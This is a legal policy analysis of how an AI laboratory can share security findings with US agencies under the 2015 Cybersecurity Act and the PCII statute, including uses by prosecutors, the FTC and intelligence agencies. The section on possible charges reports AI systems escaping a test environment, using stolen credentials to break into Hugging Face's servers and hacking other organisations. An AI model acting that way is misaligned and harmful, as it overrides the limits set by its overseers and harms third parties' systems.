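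The PCII program's manager could remove much of this doubt without waiting for the President. Part 29 lets the manager declare certain types of information protected as a category. Security assessments of the largest AI laboratories could be one such category. A correctly marked report would then count as validated on receipt.

### From submission to marking

CISA (2022) described its last changes to part 29 as editorial, so the procedure has nothing specific to AI. It works as follows:

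1. The laboratory voluntarily sends the report to the PCII Program Office or to the manager's designee. A designee is a federal employee outside the office, at CISA or another agency, to whom the manager has delegated some of its functions.
2. The laboratory marks the report with an express statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the 2002 statute. Someone who describes a finding by telephone can make the statement orally, then send a written version and a record of what they said within a reasonable time.
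3. An authorised person signs a statement that identifies the laboratory, gives its contact details and certifies that the information is not customarily public.
4. Protection begins when the office or designee receives the report, even though nobody has yet decided whether it qualifies.
5. The office acknowledges the report within 30 days and gives the laboratory a tracking number. If the submission is defective, the office must say so within the same 30 days, and the laboratory then has another 30 days to correct it.
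6. The program's manager reviews the contents "as soon as practicable". If the office initially decides that the report does not qualify, the laboratory has 30 days to respond. It can withdraw the report at any time before the final decision.
7. If the report qualifies, the office marks it as PCII and notifies the laboratory. This is called validation. If the report does not qualify, the laboratory can ask the office to return it, destroy it or keep it without protection.

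Presumed protection makes the uncertainty about AI laboratories less risky. A laboratory can submit a report, explain why its systems are critical, and get the report back if the office disagrees. Officials who read the report will still remember its contents, however, and part 29 has no rule covering what they remember. A laboratory could first submit a less sensitive finding and wait for validation before sending the rest.

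Validation is also hard to undo. The manager can remove the protection only if the laboratory asks in writing or the office determines that the information was customarily public when submitted. A later manager who doubted that AI laboratories were critical infrastructure could not remove protection from validated reports for that reason, but could refuse new ones.

Once CISA validates a report, it can authorise federal employees to read it. Contractors must sign nondisclosure agreements, and state and local governments normally have to accept the program's conditions first. CISA trains authorised users through an electronic system that also records where each report goes. CISA runs background checks on users "to the extent practicable" and can waive them in an emergency.

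### How a report can miss or lose protection

The simplest mistake is sending the report to the wrong agency. Under 6 U.S.C. § 671, only the Department of Homeland Security can receive protected submissions, and 6 CFR part 29 narrows this to the PCII office and its designees. A report sent directly to CAISI or the NSA gets no protection under the 2002 statute unless the recipient is a designee.

AI laboratories could easily make this mistake. They already work with CAISI on security, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. The June 2026 order also put the NSA in charge of classified tests of their models, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explained in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). An engineer who deals with these agencies every week may send them the report first.

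Developers know that the rules are unclear. Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he recommended using existing channels such as CAISI instead of building new ones. He also asked for clear guidance on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies provide voluntarily, including when it might become public. PCII provides much of that clarity, but only for companies that submit their information through the PCII program.

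If the laboratory sends its report to CAISI first, forwarding it to the PCII office later may not protect the copy CAISI already has. Part 29 allows "indirect" submission, so CAISI could perhaps pass a marked report to the office on the laboratory's behalf, but it would still have the earlier copy. The laboratory should send the report to the PCII office first and ask it to share the marked version with CAISI.

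Section 673(c) of the U.S. Code does not stop agencies from obtaining the same information by other lawful means and using it as other laws allow. If an NSA team discovers finding B during its own test, or an employee describes it to the FBI, submitting a PCII report afterwards protects only the report and does not restrict how the agency uses what it learned independently.

This also complicates any plan to use both laws. Suppose a laboratory submits its full report as PCII and separately sends a short note on finding A through the 2015 Act's web form. Because the government would then have obtained the facts in the note outside the 2002 statute, the PCII limits probably would not apply to the note, though the 2015 Act's limits would. Using both channels makes sense if the laboratory wants the seven federal bodies to receive the technical details quickly, but the note should omit anything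 the laboratory wants only PCII users to see.

Protection also fails if Homeland Security used its legal powers to compel the submission, because the statute covers only voluntary submissions. ARI wants AI designated as critical infrastructure, partly so that AI companies would have to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The designation would strengthen a laboratory's claim to be critical infrastructure. But if the 2022 law required the laboratory to report finding C to CISA, the report would not be voluntary, and the laboratory would have to rely on that law's protections instead.

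A voluntary PCII submission does not satisfy a duty to report the same information elsewhere. In a securities lawsuit, the statute does not count statements in certain securities filings, or documents that accompany an offer of shares, as voluntary, so a laboratory that sells shares to the public cannot use PCII to shield what it tells investors about its security.

Leaving out the express statement is the easiest mistake to fix. If the report reached the PCII office, the laboratory has 30 days to correct the defect after the office points it out, and the office may add the label itself. Markings still matter after validation because part 29 requires other agencies to follow its rules when they receive correctly marked PCII from the office or a designee. If an official copies a paragraph into an unmarked email, the next reader is more likely to ignore the limits.

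### What officials may use a report for

Section 673(a)(1)(D) of the U.S. Code prohibits federal officials from using or disclosing PCII for purposes other than those of the statute unless the laboratory consents in writing. It makes exceptions for criminal investigations and prosecutions, and for disclosures to Congress and the Government Accountability Office.

How strict the limit is depends on the list of permitted purposes, which Part 29 takes from the statute's description of why an agency receives the information. Officials may use the information to secure critical infrastructure and protected systems, analyse threats, issue warnings, and restore systems after an incident. They may also use it for "interdependency study", which means working out how a failure in one system would affect others, such as what happens to hospitals when a data centre loses power. The list ends with any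 "other informational purpose".

A broad reading of "other informational purpose" would allow almost any use, because officials usually read reports for information. But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and here those items are mostly about protecting and repairing infrastructure. On that narrower reading, CISA could study finding B to learn how laboratories protect their weights, but an official could not use it to gain an advantage in contract negotiations with the laboratory.

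The statute does not clearly settle other cases. Suppose officials read in a PCII report that a laboratory guards its model weights poorly, and decide that the Defense Department should stop buying its models. They could say that this serves a security purpose because it protects critical government systems from an insecure supplier. The laboratory could reply that it submitted the report to get help fixing the problem, and that officials were using it to punish the laboratory.

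The wording of part 29 is looser in places. It refers to "other appropriate purposes" and includes the "preemption" and "disruption" of terrorist threats, which sound more like operations than study. It also lets CISA's leaders authorise access for a lawful purpose under the 2002 statute or "other law, regulation, or legal authority". A regulation cannot permit a use that the statute forbids, so section 673 should still govern how people use the information once they have access. But the number of people who get access could be large.

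The two laws therefore present a laboratory with different risks:

| | 2015 Act | PCII |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A short technical note | A full assessment report |
| Where to send it | Any federal agency, but normally CISA's system for protection from lawsuits | The PCII office or a designee |
| Required wording | None | Express statement and signed certification |
| Who receives it next | Seven federal bodies | People whom CISA authorises |
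| Permitted uses | A closed list, with some separate exceptions | The statute's purposes, including "other informational purpose", with some exceptions |
| Main doubt about coverage | Whether each detail is "necessary" | Whether the system is critical infrastructure or a protected system |

PCII gives the laboratory a better chance of keeping the number of readers small, but the 2015 Act gives those readers more specific instructions.

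### The PCII office after CISA's staff cuts

These protections depend on the PCII office, a small office in CISA's Infrastructure Security Division. It protects, analyses and shares what companies submit, according to CISA's *Infrastructure Information*. CISA lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly to prevent the 'worst that could happen'* (Smalley, 2026). In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary promised to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The Infrastructure Security Division was among the hiring priorities.

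It is unclear how many of the departing staff worked on PCII, how many submissions the office now receives, or how long validation takes. A staff shortage could cause long delays, because only the program's manager can validate a report outside the approved categories, and part 29 sets no deadline for the decision.

A correctly submitted report should stay protected during a delay, because the presumption of protection continues until the office makes a final decision. But the delay leaves the laboratory unsure whether its claim to be critical infrastructure will succeed. It also makes the submission less useful, because nobody can use a warning that sits unread in CISA's system.

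Part 29 requires PCII officers at each participating agency to inspect how their own agency handles the information. Because these checks are internal, they give a laboratory little evidence that the program works. Before submitting anything, the laboratory should ask the office how long validation currently takes, whether it has validated a report from an AI company, and when someone outside the program last audited it. If the office cannot answer, the laboratory could send a harmless test submission and see whether an acknowledgement arrives within 30 days.

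### Findings A, B and C under the 2002 statute

Finding A, the unknown flaw in widely used software, is the easiest to submit as PCII. The information has to relate to the security of critical infrastructure, but the AI laboratory does not have to own that infrastructure or be critical infrastructure itself. If power companies and hospitals run the software, the flaw affects their systems. The submission should name some of the critical organisations or industries that use the software.

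CISA can then warn other users about the flaw, but section 673(g) of the U.S. Code requires it to hide who reported the flaw. CISA would not have to send the full technical details to the seven bodies that receive indicators under the 2015 Act. PCII does not restrict what the laboratory does with its own information, so the laboratory can tell the software's maker at the same time. However, the PCII limits will not cover any description of the flaw that the maker itself sends to CISA.

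Finding B is a permission error that lets too many staff read the weights. A report on it is a vulnerability assessment in the ordinary sense, and the laboratory could include the interviews and diagrams that it would have to leave out under the 2015 Act. But the laboratory must connect the error to critical infrastructure, which depends on the status of its systems. The error does not stop a hospital from using the model. The laboratory could argue, however, that someone with a stolen copy could search it for weaknesses and then attack the version that hospitals use. This argument is plausible for a model with customers in critical infrastructure, but much weaker for an unreleased research model.

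Finding C, the suspicious logs, has the same coverage problem. If the laboratory's systems qualify, the laboratory does not have to prove that the employee stole anything, because the statute covers potential as well as actual compromises. The laboratory could submit months of logs, which the 2015 Act might not protect in bulk, and explain that a faulty backup might have produced the entries. It should still remove details about the employee that investigators do not need.

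The laboratory should also decide whom to tell first. If it has already given the logs to the FBI, a later PCII submission will not restrict the FBI's copy. Even if it sends them only to the PCII office, prosecutors may be able to use them under the exception for criminal investigations.

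## What prosecutors and regulators may do with a finding

The 2015 Act and the PCII statute both let prosecutors use the information a company shares, and both restrict how regulators use it. Companies that report a weakness usually hope that officials will pursue the attacker and leave them alone, and the two statutes only partly support that hope. The 2015 Act is stricter about which crimes prosecutors may use the information for, while the PCII statute does more to keep a finding out of civil lawsuits.

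### The crimes a theft of weights would involve

Three of the permitted purposes in section 1504(d)(5)(A) of the U.S. Code concern danger and crime. Clauses (iii) and (iv), on specific threats of death or serious physical or economic harm and on serious threats to minors, do not require the threat to involve computers. Clause (v) covers crimes that arise from a threat in clause (iii), as well as three groups of offences in title 18, the federal criminal code:

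- sections 1028 to 1030, on identity fraud, fraud with passwords and similar "access devices", and computer intrusion
- chapter 37, on espionage and censorship
- chapter 90, on trade secrets.

A thief who took model weights would probably commit at least one of these offences. An outsider who broke into the laboratory's network would violate section 1030, and an employee who used a colleague's password might commit access-device fraud. Chapter 90 covers both theft of trade secrets, which could include copying the weights for a rival company, and economic espionage, which could include copying them for a foreign government. Chapter 37 mainly protects national defence information, so it would apply only if the thief took such information.

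Computer intrusion may be hard to prove against an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to open a file do not break section 1030 by opening it for an improper reason. If the employee in finding C had permission to read the weights, prosecutors would probably rely on trade secret law instead. But information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A defence lawyer could use the loose permissions in finding B to argue that the laboratory did not take such measures.

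Section 673(a)(1)(D) of the U.S. Code lets officials use a report protected as PCII to investigate or prosecute "a criminal act". It does not list the offences that qualify, so the act could be anything from espionage to a minor regulatory crime. Section 29.8 of the PCII regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, extends the exception to state, local and foreign governments if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. British prosecutors could therefore receive a report from a laboratory with an office in London. The official who discloses the report must notify the PCII program manager in writing at the same time, but the section does not require anyone to notify the laboratory.

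The first version of the 2002 bill would only have exempted information about vulnerabilities from freedom of information requests. A later version added several protections that industry representatives had sought, including limits on civil lawsuits and on how federal employees could use the information (Congressional Research Service, 2003). That version also made an exception to the limit on federal employees for criminal cases.

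### When the laboratory is the suspect

Neither statute exempts the company that supplied the information. The 2015 Act's protection from liability, in section 1505 of the U.S. Code, covers lawsuits over the sharing itself but gives no immunity from prosecution. A company can also be criminally responsible under American law for what its employees do at work, if they act at least partly for its benefit.

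Suppose the FBI investigates leads from the logs in finding C and learns that the employee had previously brought a rival's training code to the laboratory, which used it. The laboratory reported the matter as a victim, but it might now be a suspect in a different trade secret case. Prosecutors could use the logs in that case under either statute.

The range of other possible charges is much wider under PCII:

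| Possible charge | Who might face it | Use of a 2015 Act indicator | Use of a PCII report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | An outside thief, or a laboratory whose AI agents broke into other systems | Allowed | Allowed |
| Theft of trade secrets | The employee in finding C, or a company that received the copy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Illegal export of technology | The employee or a buyer | Only if the offence arises from a specific threat of serious harm | Allowed |
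| Defrauding investors about security | The laboratory or its executives | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Lying to federal officials | Anyone who misleads investigators | Probably forbidden | Allowed |

The entries marked "probably" depend on how broadly a court would read clause (v). A prosecutor might argue that lying to investors about security creates a specific threat of serious economic harm, and that the fraud arises from that threat. But that reading would cover almost any large financial crime, and Congress would then have had little reason to list particular offences.

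An AI company could now plausibly be prosecuted for computer intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts have since debated whether section 1030 (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) could apply to the companies.

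Some legal experts told the Associated Press that criminal cases would face an extremely high burden. The models acted autonomously, and there is no evidence that the companies designed them to hack other networks (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, said accountability would depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had.

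Security assessments are good evidence of what a company knew. If testers warned a laboratory in May that its testing environment had an open route to the internet, and a model used that route in July, the May report would help a prosecutor show that the laboratory had ignored a known danger. The same report would help the laboratory if it had closed the route in June.

The Justice Department, which receives every indicator shared under the 2015 Act, is paying more attention to AI companies. In November it created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). On 3 December it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). In the nine-page memo, the department promised to prosecute AI misconduct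 but said it would not be a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also said companies should have rigorous internal controls and should find and fix problems quickly.

This guidance gives a laboratory some reason to commission an assessment and keep a record of its repairs. It also makes the 2015 Act's distinction between criminal and civil cases more important. Clause (v) permits prosecutions but not civil suits, even ones that the same task force coordinates.

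### The objection that the Act became an investigative law

The crime clauses were among the most disputed parts of the 2015 bill. Investigators often need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get a company's customer records. The bill let companies give the government indicators despite most other laws, including privacy laws, and let the government use them to prosecute crimes. Civil liberties groups objected that a law for defending computers would become a source of evidence for investigators. Senator Ron Wyden, who cast the only vote against the bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that without adequate privacy protections it would be "a surveillance bill by another name".

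The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, replied that sharing was voluntary, that companies had to remove irrelevant personal information, and that the bill limited what the government could do with the rest. Before the Senate voted, they also made a concession by removing a provision in the committee's version that allowed officials to use indicators in cases of serious violent felonies, such as robbery and arson.

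Congress later loosened another part of the bill. The Senate's version referred to an "imminent" threat of death or serious harm, but the final Act requires only a "specific" threat, so officials can act on a danger that is still months away.

The critics were right that the clauses go beyond defending computers. If officials notice signs of a planned kidnapping in a network log, they can act on them even though the kidnapping does not threaten the network. Most people would want them to, but they would then be using the log for an ordinary criminal investigation. The sponsors' case is stronger for stolen model weights, because the thief would probably have committed one of the listed offences and the laboratory presumably wants the thief caught. The employee in finding C has more reason to share the critics' concern, because the laboratory, not the employee, decides whether to send the logs.

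### How the 2015 Act restricts regulators

Section 1504(d)(5)(D) of the U.S. Code prohibits federal, state, tribal and local governments from using indicators "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of a company. They also cannot use indicators to regulate what a company does to comply with mandatory standards. Protected activities include monitoring a network, operating defensive measures and sharing indicators.

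The word "lawful" could weaken the ban considerably. Suppose the laboratory in the example told customers that only 20 people could read its weights, and finding B shows that 400 could. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might call that statement deceptive. Deceptive practices are illegal, so the agency could argue that the ban does not apply.

This argument is too broad, because every enforcement action accuses someone of breaking the law. If an accusation were enough to lift the ban, the words "including an enforcement action" would have no effect. A court would probably look for a reading that gives those words effect. It might, for example, distinguish the false statement, which is unlawful, from the permission error, which may not be. The laboratory would then still be at legal risk over the false statement.

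A better argument for the laboratory is that the Act permits only the purposes it lists, and consumer protection is not one of them. The FTC could reply that making the laboratory fix its permissions protects an information system, which is a cybersecurity purpose. That might justify an order to fix a weakness that still exists, but it would be a poor reason to punish the laboratory over an old advertisement after it had corrected the error.

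Under one important exception to the ban, an agency may use indicators to "inform the development or implementation" of regulations for information systems if its authority relates specifically to preventing or mitigating cybersecurity threats. For instance, if Congress told an agency to write security standards for model weights, the agency could read finding B and decide to require regular checks of who has access. The FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices does not seem specific enough to qualify.

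The exception makes more sense if "implementation" covers general decisions, such as updating a standard or explaining how to meet it, and cases against particular companies stay under the ban. An agency might say that it implements a rule by fining those who break it, but that reading would let the exception defeat the ban for the agencies most interested in a laboratory's security.

Similar rules apply when an indicator reaches a state government. Section 1503(d)(4) of the U.S. Code lets states use the indicator for the purposes on the federal list, prohibits them from using it to regulate lawful activity, and contains a similar exception for cybersecurity rules. The list is hard for state prosecutors to apply because the offences it names are federal. A state prosecutor using finding C in a case under state trade secret law might have to show that the theft involved a specific threat of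 serious economic harm.

On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety. If they brought a similar case about a laboratory's security, the Act would restrict their use of the indicator, but they could still demand the laboratory's own records.

### PCII's protection in civil cases

Unlike the 2015 Act, PCII protection limits what people suing a laboratory can do with its report. Section 673(a)(1)(C) of the U.S. Code prohibits any government body "or any third party" from using a protected report directly in a civil action without the laboratory's written consent. The laboratory must have submitted the report in good faith, so this protection might fail if the laboratory submitted it only to keep it from a court.

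The limit could matter to companies whose AI agents attack others. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over such attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for what autonomous AI does remains an open legal question. If a laboratory sued over such an attack had submitted an assessment as PCII, the plaintiff could not use the government's copy as evidence but could still ask the court to make the laboratory produce its own.

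The word "directly" leaves room for indirect use. An official might read the report, learn that the access settings were wrong, and then write a demand for those settings without quoting the report. Other provisions partly restrict this. The statute separately limits federal employees to using the information for the statute's own purposes, and section 29.8 of the rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars anyone from using PCII "directly or indirectly, for any collateral regulatory purpose".

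The rules do not define "collateral". Section 29.3, in eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII*, contrasts collateral regulatory purposes with securing critical infrastructure, and requires an agency to get written consent from both the PCII program manager and the submitter before using PCII for collateral purposes. A consumer protection case over finding B would be collateral on any ordinary reading. The answer is less clear for an agency whose whole job is to set security rules for critical infrastructure, because it could argue that enforcing those rules is the purpose of the PCII statute.

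The ban on collateral regulatory purposes is also easier to change than the limits in the 2015 Act, because it is in regulations that the Department of Homeland Security can amend. The limits on civil lawsuits and on how federal employees use the information are in the PCII statute, so only Congress can change them.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

Both statutes restrict what officials may do with the copy the laboratory shared, but they do not make the underlying facts secret. The laboratory still has its own copy of the report and the access settings, logs and emails that the testers examined. A regulator with the power to demand records can ask for all of them.

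The FTC's investigation of AI companies shows how this could happen. The agency began it in the summer of 2026 and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas, sent on 14 October, are civil investigative demands, which help the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

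The public descriptions of the demands give only broad categories, so it is unclear whether the demands mention security assessments by name. But an assessment that describes a suspected theft is a document about a security incident, and one that describes weak permissions could easily count as a document about safeguarding practices. A company could object that the demands followed incidents in which models misbehaved, so "safeguarding" should mean controls on models. That objection might exclude finding B, but it would be a weak reason to withhold finding C unless the company could show that no security incident had occurred.

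The investigation also shows that hiring outsiders does not keep an assessment out of the agency's reach. It covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Curi's source expected the agency to send demands to other organisations later. A testing firm that keeps a copy of its report could receive such a demand, and a confidentiality clause in its contract with the laboratory would not normally let it refuse a valid one.

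A company can still be compelled to give investigators a finding it has already sent to CISA. Under section 1504(c)(1)(E) of the U.S. Code, the Homeland Security reporting system does not limit "legally compelled participation in a Federal investigation". The PCII statute also does not stop agencies from obtaining the same information by other lawful means.

If the laboratory's lawyers commissioned the assessment to help them give legal advice, the laboratory could claim that legal privilege protects the report. Under both statutes, sharing the report with the government does not waive that privilege. But privilege protects communications with lawyers, so it would not cover the faulty access settings themselves. Courts can also reject the claim. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a security firm's report, because the firm would have written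 much the same report without any prospect of a lawsuit.

The restrictions are still useful because they are meant to leave a company no worse off for sharing than for staying silent. A regulator that doesn't know about finding B has to ask broad questions and read thousands of documents. If it could freely read CISA's copy, it would know exactly which settings to request.

Keeping that knowledge from regulators may be difficult in practice. The Director of National Intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs it with a Pentagon official. The Defense Department and the director's office receive indicators under the 2015 Act. An official from either one would violate the Act by passing on finding B for use in a consumer protection case. But mentioning it in conversation would leave little evidence, and the FTC could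 later ask for the right records without explaining how it knew about them.

### Whether to share findings B and C

Prosecutors have little use for finding B on its own, because a permission error is not normally a crime. The finding becomes more dangerous to the laboratory if executives told investors that access to the weights was tightly controlled. Prosecutors could use a PCII report in a fraud case, but they probably could not use an indicator shared under the 2015 Act. If the laboratory is more worried about lawsuits from customers, PCII gives better protection. The laboratory should check what it has said publicly about its security before choosing between the two.

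In either case, the laboratory should correct the permissions and record when it did so. The FTC can demand the access settings under either statute, and a laboratory that found and fixed the error itself will have a better answer for the agency than one that left the error in place.

Finding C will probably be available to prosecutors whichever statute the laboratory uses. The 2015 Act at least limits prosecutors to the listed offences and crimes arising from serious threats, and inspectors general must count the prosecutions that use indicators. Since a PCII report could support a case about any crime, the laboratory should leave months of unrelated staff activity out of it. The caveat about a faulty backup also matters, because neither statute gives the employee special protection from a mistaken accusation.

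The White House has made it less clear whether reporting finding C is voluntary. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose "incidents involving their models" and cooperate with law enforcement. They called this "not optional" but did not explain how they would enforce it (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement was about models that misbehave, but officials could say that it also covers stolen models.

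A PCII submission should still count as voluntary after the White House statement, because the statement is not an order from the Department of Homeland Security. However, the definition of "voluntary" in section 671 of the U.S. Code excludes information that a company submits "during regulatory proceedings". This phrase probably refers to what a company tells a regulator as part of a proceeding, but the FTC could argue that it covers anything a company submits while under investigation. A laboratory that expects an investigation would avoid this dispute by sending its report to the PCII office before the investigation begins.

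The task force's statement also mentioned a memorandum of understanding that the President had secured with the leading AI laboratories. If that memorandum calls for incident reports, and the laboratory reports finding C to the task force because of it, officials could treat the report as a separate disclosure that the 2015 Act does not cover. The laboratory should therefore send the relevant log entries to CISA under the Act first, and tell the task force no more than the memorandum requires.

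## Whether intelligence agencies may use a finding offensively

Suppose the laboratory reports finding A, the unpatched flaw in widely used software, to CISA under the 2015 Act. The report then goes to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA could use the flaw to read the email of a foreign ministry that runs the same software.

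Neither the 2015 Act nor the PCII statute mentions intelligence agencies using a finding offensively. On a natural reading both forbid it, but the 2015 Act has exceptions for intelligence and military work that a government lawyer could rely on.

### The case against offensive use

Section 1504(d)(5)(A) of the U.S. Code lets agencies use an indicator "solely for" five listed purposes, which do not include collecting foreign intelligence. Subparagraph (B) separately bans any use the list does not permit, which makes it very hard to argue that the five purposes are only examples.

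The closest fit is clause (i), a cybersecurity purpose. Reading the ministry's email might help American diplomats, but it would not protect anyone's computer.

Clause (ii) lets officials use an indicator to identify a threat or "a security vulnerability". A government lawyer could argue that the NSA identifies a vulnerability when it scans the ministry's network for the flaw. That might justify the scan, but an agency that then reads the email is exploiting the vulnerability, not identifying it. The definition of an indicator in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) also lists the exploitation of a vulnerability separately from the vulnerability itself.

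Both the laboratory and the government could rely on section 1507(j), in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. Under it, nothing in the Act authorises an agency to use shared information for a purpose the Act does not permit, or modifies "any existing authority" to do so. The laboratory's lawyer would read this to mean that the Act gives agencies no new powers. A government lawyer could reply that the NSA was exploiting software flaws long before 2015, and that Congress did not change this power.

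The wording allows both readings, but the government's would contradict the flat ban in section 1504(d)(5)(B), and courts try to read the parts of a statute consistently. The laboratory should therefore base its argument on that ban and treat section 1507(j) as secondary.

### Break-ins that the list permits

The list restricts the purpose of an operation, not the technique, so it permits some break-ins. Suppose criminals are using the flaw described in finding A to attack American hospitals. If the NSA uses the same flaw to enter the criminals' server and find out which hospitals are next, its purpose is to protect information systems from a threat.

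An agency does not need to call its operation a "defensive measure" for it to have a cybersecurity purpose under the Act. The laboratory might object that Congress excluded this kind of counterattack, because a defensive measure cannot give unauthorised access to someone else's system. But Congress wrote that exclusion in terms of private companies that operate such measures.

Clause (ii) also covers identifying the *source* of a threat, which is ordinary work for an intelligence agency. Clause (iii) goes further by allowing officials to use an indicator to prevent a specific threat of death. If a group were planning a bombing, an agency could use finding A to get into the group's phones without relying on any exception, as long as other law allowed the operation.

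The difficult cases involve foreign governments that sometimes attack American networks. An official might argue that reading a foreign ministry's email protects American computers because the emails could mention a future attack. If such a remote benefit were enough, almost any espionage would count as cybersecurity. The definition requires protection from a threat or vulnerability, so a court would probably want the agency to identify a specific one.

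### The exceptions for intelligence and military operations

Section 1507(c)(2) is more worrying for the laboratory. Under it, nothing in the Act, including the list of permitted uses, may be read "to affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". If the President has authorised the NSA to spy on the ministry, a government lawyer can argue that applying the list would affect an authorised intelligence activity.

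This argument would leave too much of the Act without effect. The exception treats law enforcement and intelligence alike, so if it exempted every authorised intelligence operation from the list, it would also exempt every authorised criminal investigation. There would then have been no reason to argue about which crimes to include. Prosecutors could use an indicator in a robbery case, even though the bill's sponsors removed serious violent felonies from the list before the Senate voted.

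A narrower reading leaves the list intact and still gives the exception some effect. If the NSA discovered the flaw in finding A years ago and is already using it against the ministry, this reading lets the agency continue despite the laboratory's report, because it relies on its own discovery. The heading of section 1507(c), "Protection of sources and methods", supports this reading, as do the paragraphs on either side, which concern classified information.

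Section 1507(m) preserves the Defense Secretary's authority under section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. Section 394 requires the Secretary to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them in defence of the United States and its allies. The operations may be clandestine and may take place outside any armed conflict, including for "preparation of the environment", which can mean gaining access to an opponent's network in case the military needs it later.

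When Congress passed the 2015 Act, the military provision covered only responses to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power, and the heading of section 1507(m) still describes it that way. In 2018 Congress broadened the provision and, in the same law, updated the 2015 Act's reference to it. The text of the exception refers to all of section 394. The laboratory could argue from the old heading that the exception still covers only responses to attacks, but a heading rarely overrides clear text.

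Section 394 does not, however, approve any particular operation. Lawfare's *New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA?* described the original version as "not a blank check", because the military needs authorisation from another source. A power to conduct operations also differs from a right to use particular information in them. Section 1507(m) can leave the military free to operate against the ministry while the list stops it from using the laboratory's report to gain access.

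The military's lawyers would answer that restricting the means the military can use also restricts its authority. This is more persuasive when a foreign power is attacking American systems, but the operation would then probably have a cybersecurity purpose anyway.

On the text alone, the laboratory has the better argument against ordinary espionage. Before relying on that argument, its lawyers should check for court decisions and published opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch. Courts seldom rule on secret operations, because people who sue must normally show that the operation affected them. Government lawyers may therefore settle the question in a classified memo. During the debate on the 2015 bill, Senator Wyden complained that the Justice Department was withholding a legal opinion relevant to the bill.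 That opinion concerned commercial service agreements, not offensive use, but a company deciding whether to share information could not read it.

### PCII's purpose clause

Section 673 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which limits how officials use protected critical infrastructure information (PCII), has exceptions for criminal cases and for Congress and its auditors, but none for intelligence or military operations. A court would normally infer that Congress did not mean to exempt intelligence. Breaking into a foreign ministry also has little to do with protecting or repairing infrastructure.

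A government lawyer would start with the vaguest of the permitted purposes, "analysis" and "other informational purpose", since intelligence agencies exist to gather and analyse information. The lawyer could also point out that state and local governments may use a report only to protect critical infrastructure or protected systems, or in a criminal case. Courts usually assume that Congress means different things when it uses different words, so federal officials presumably have more freedom.

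Permission to use reports for informational purposes probably covers some uses that do not directly protect anything, but the extra freedom seems to be for study. For example, an economist at CISA could use a report to estimate what a data centre failure would cost. An agency that uses a reported flaw to enter someone's network is using the report as a tool rather than for study.

Terrorism is a harder case. The PCII rules, which FindLaw reproduces, refer to disrupting terrorist threats, and an agency could cite that reference to justify entering a terrorist group's network. The laboratory could reply that the statute overrides the rules, but a judge might well accept that disrupting a plot against a power station counts as securing critical infrastructure.

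### Five possible uses of the findings

The answer depends on the target and the reason for the operation as well as the finding. These are the most likely results if the finding qualifies for protection and other law permits the operation:

| Possible use | 2015 Act | PCII |
|---|---|---|
| Using finding A to read a foreign ministry's email | Probably forbidden, but section 1507(c)(2) leaves some doubt | Probably forbidden |
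| Using finding A to enter a server from which criminals are attacking hospitals | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Using finding A to enter the phones of people planning a specific bombing | Allowed | Unclear, but part 29 helps the agency |
| Looking for the mistake in finding B at a foreign AI laboratory | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Using the logs in finding C to locate stolen weights and enter the server that holds them | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

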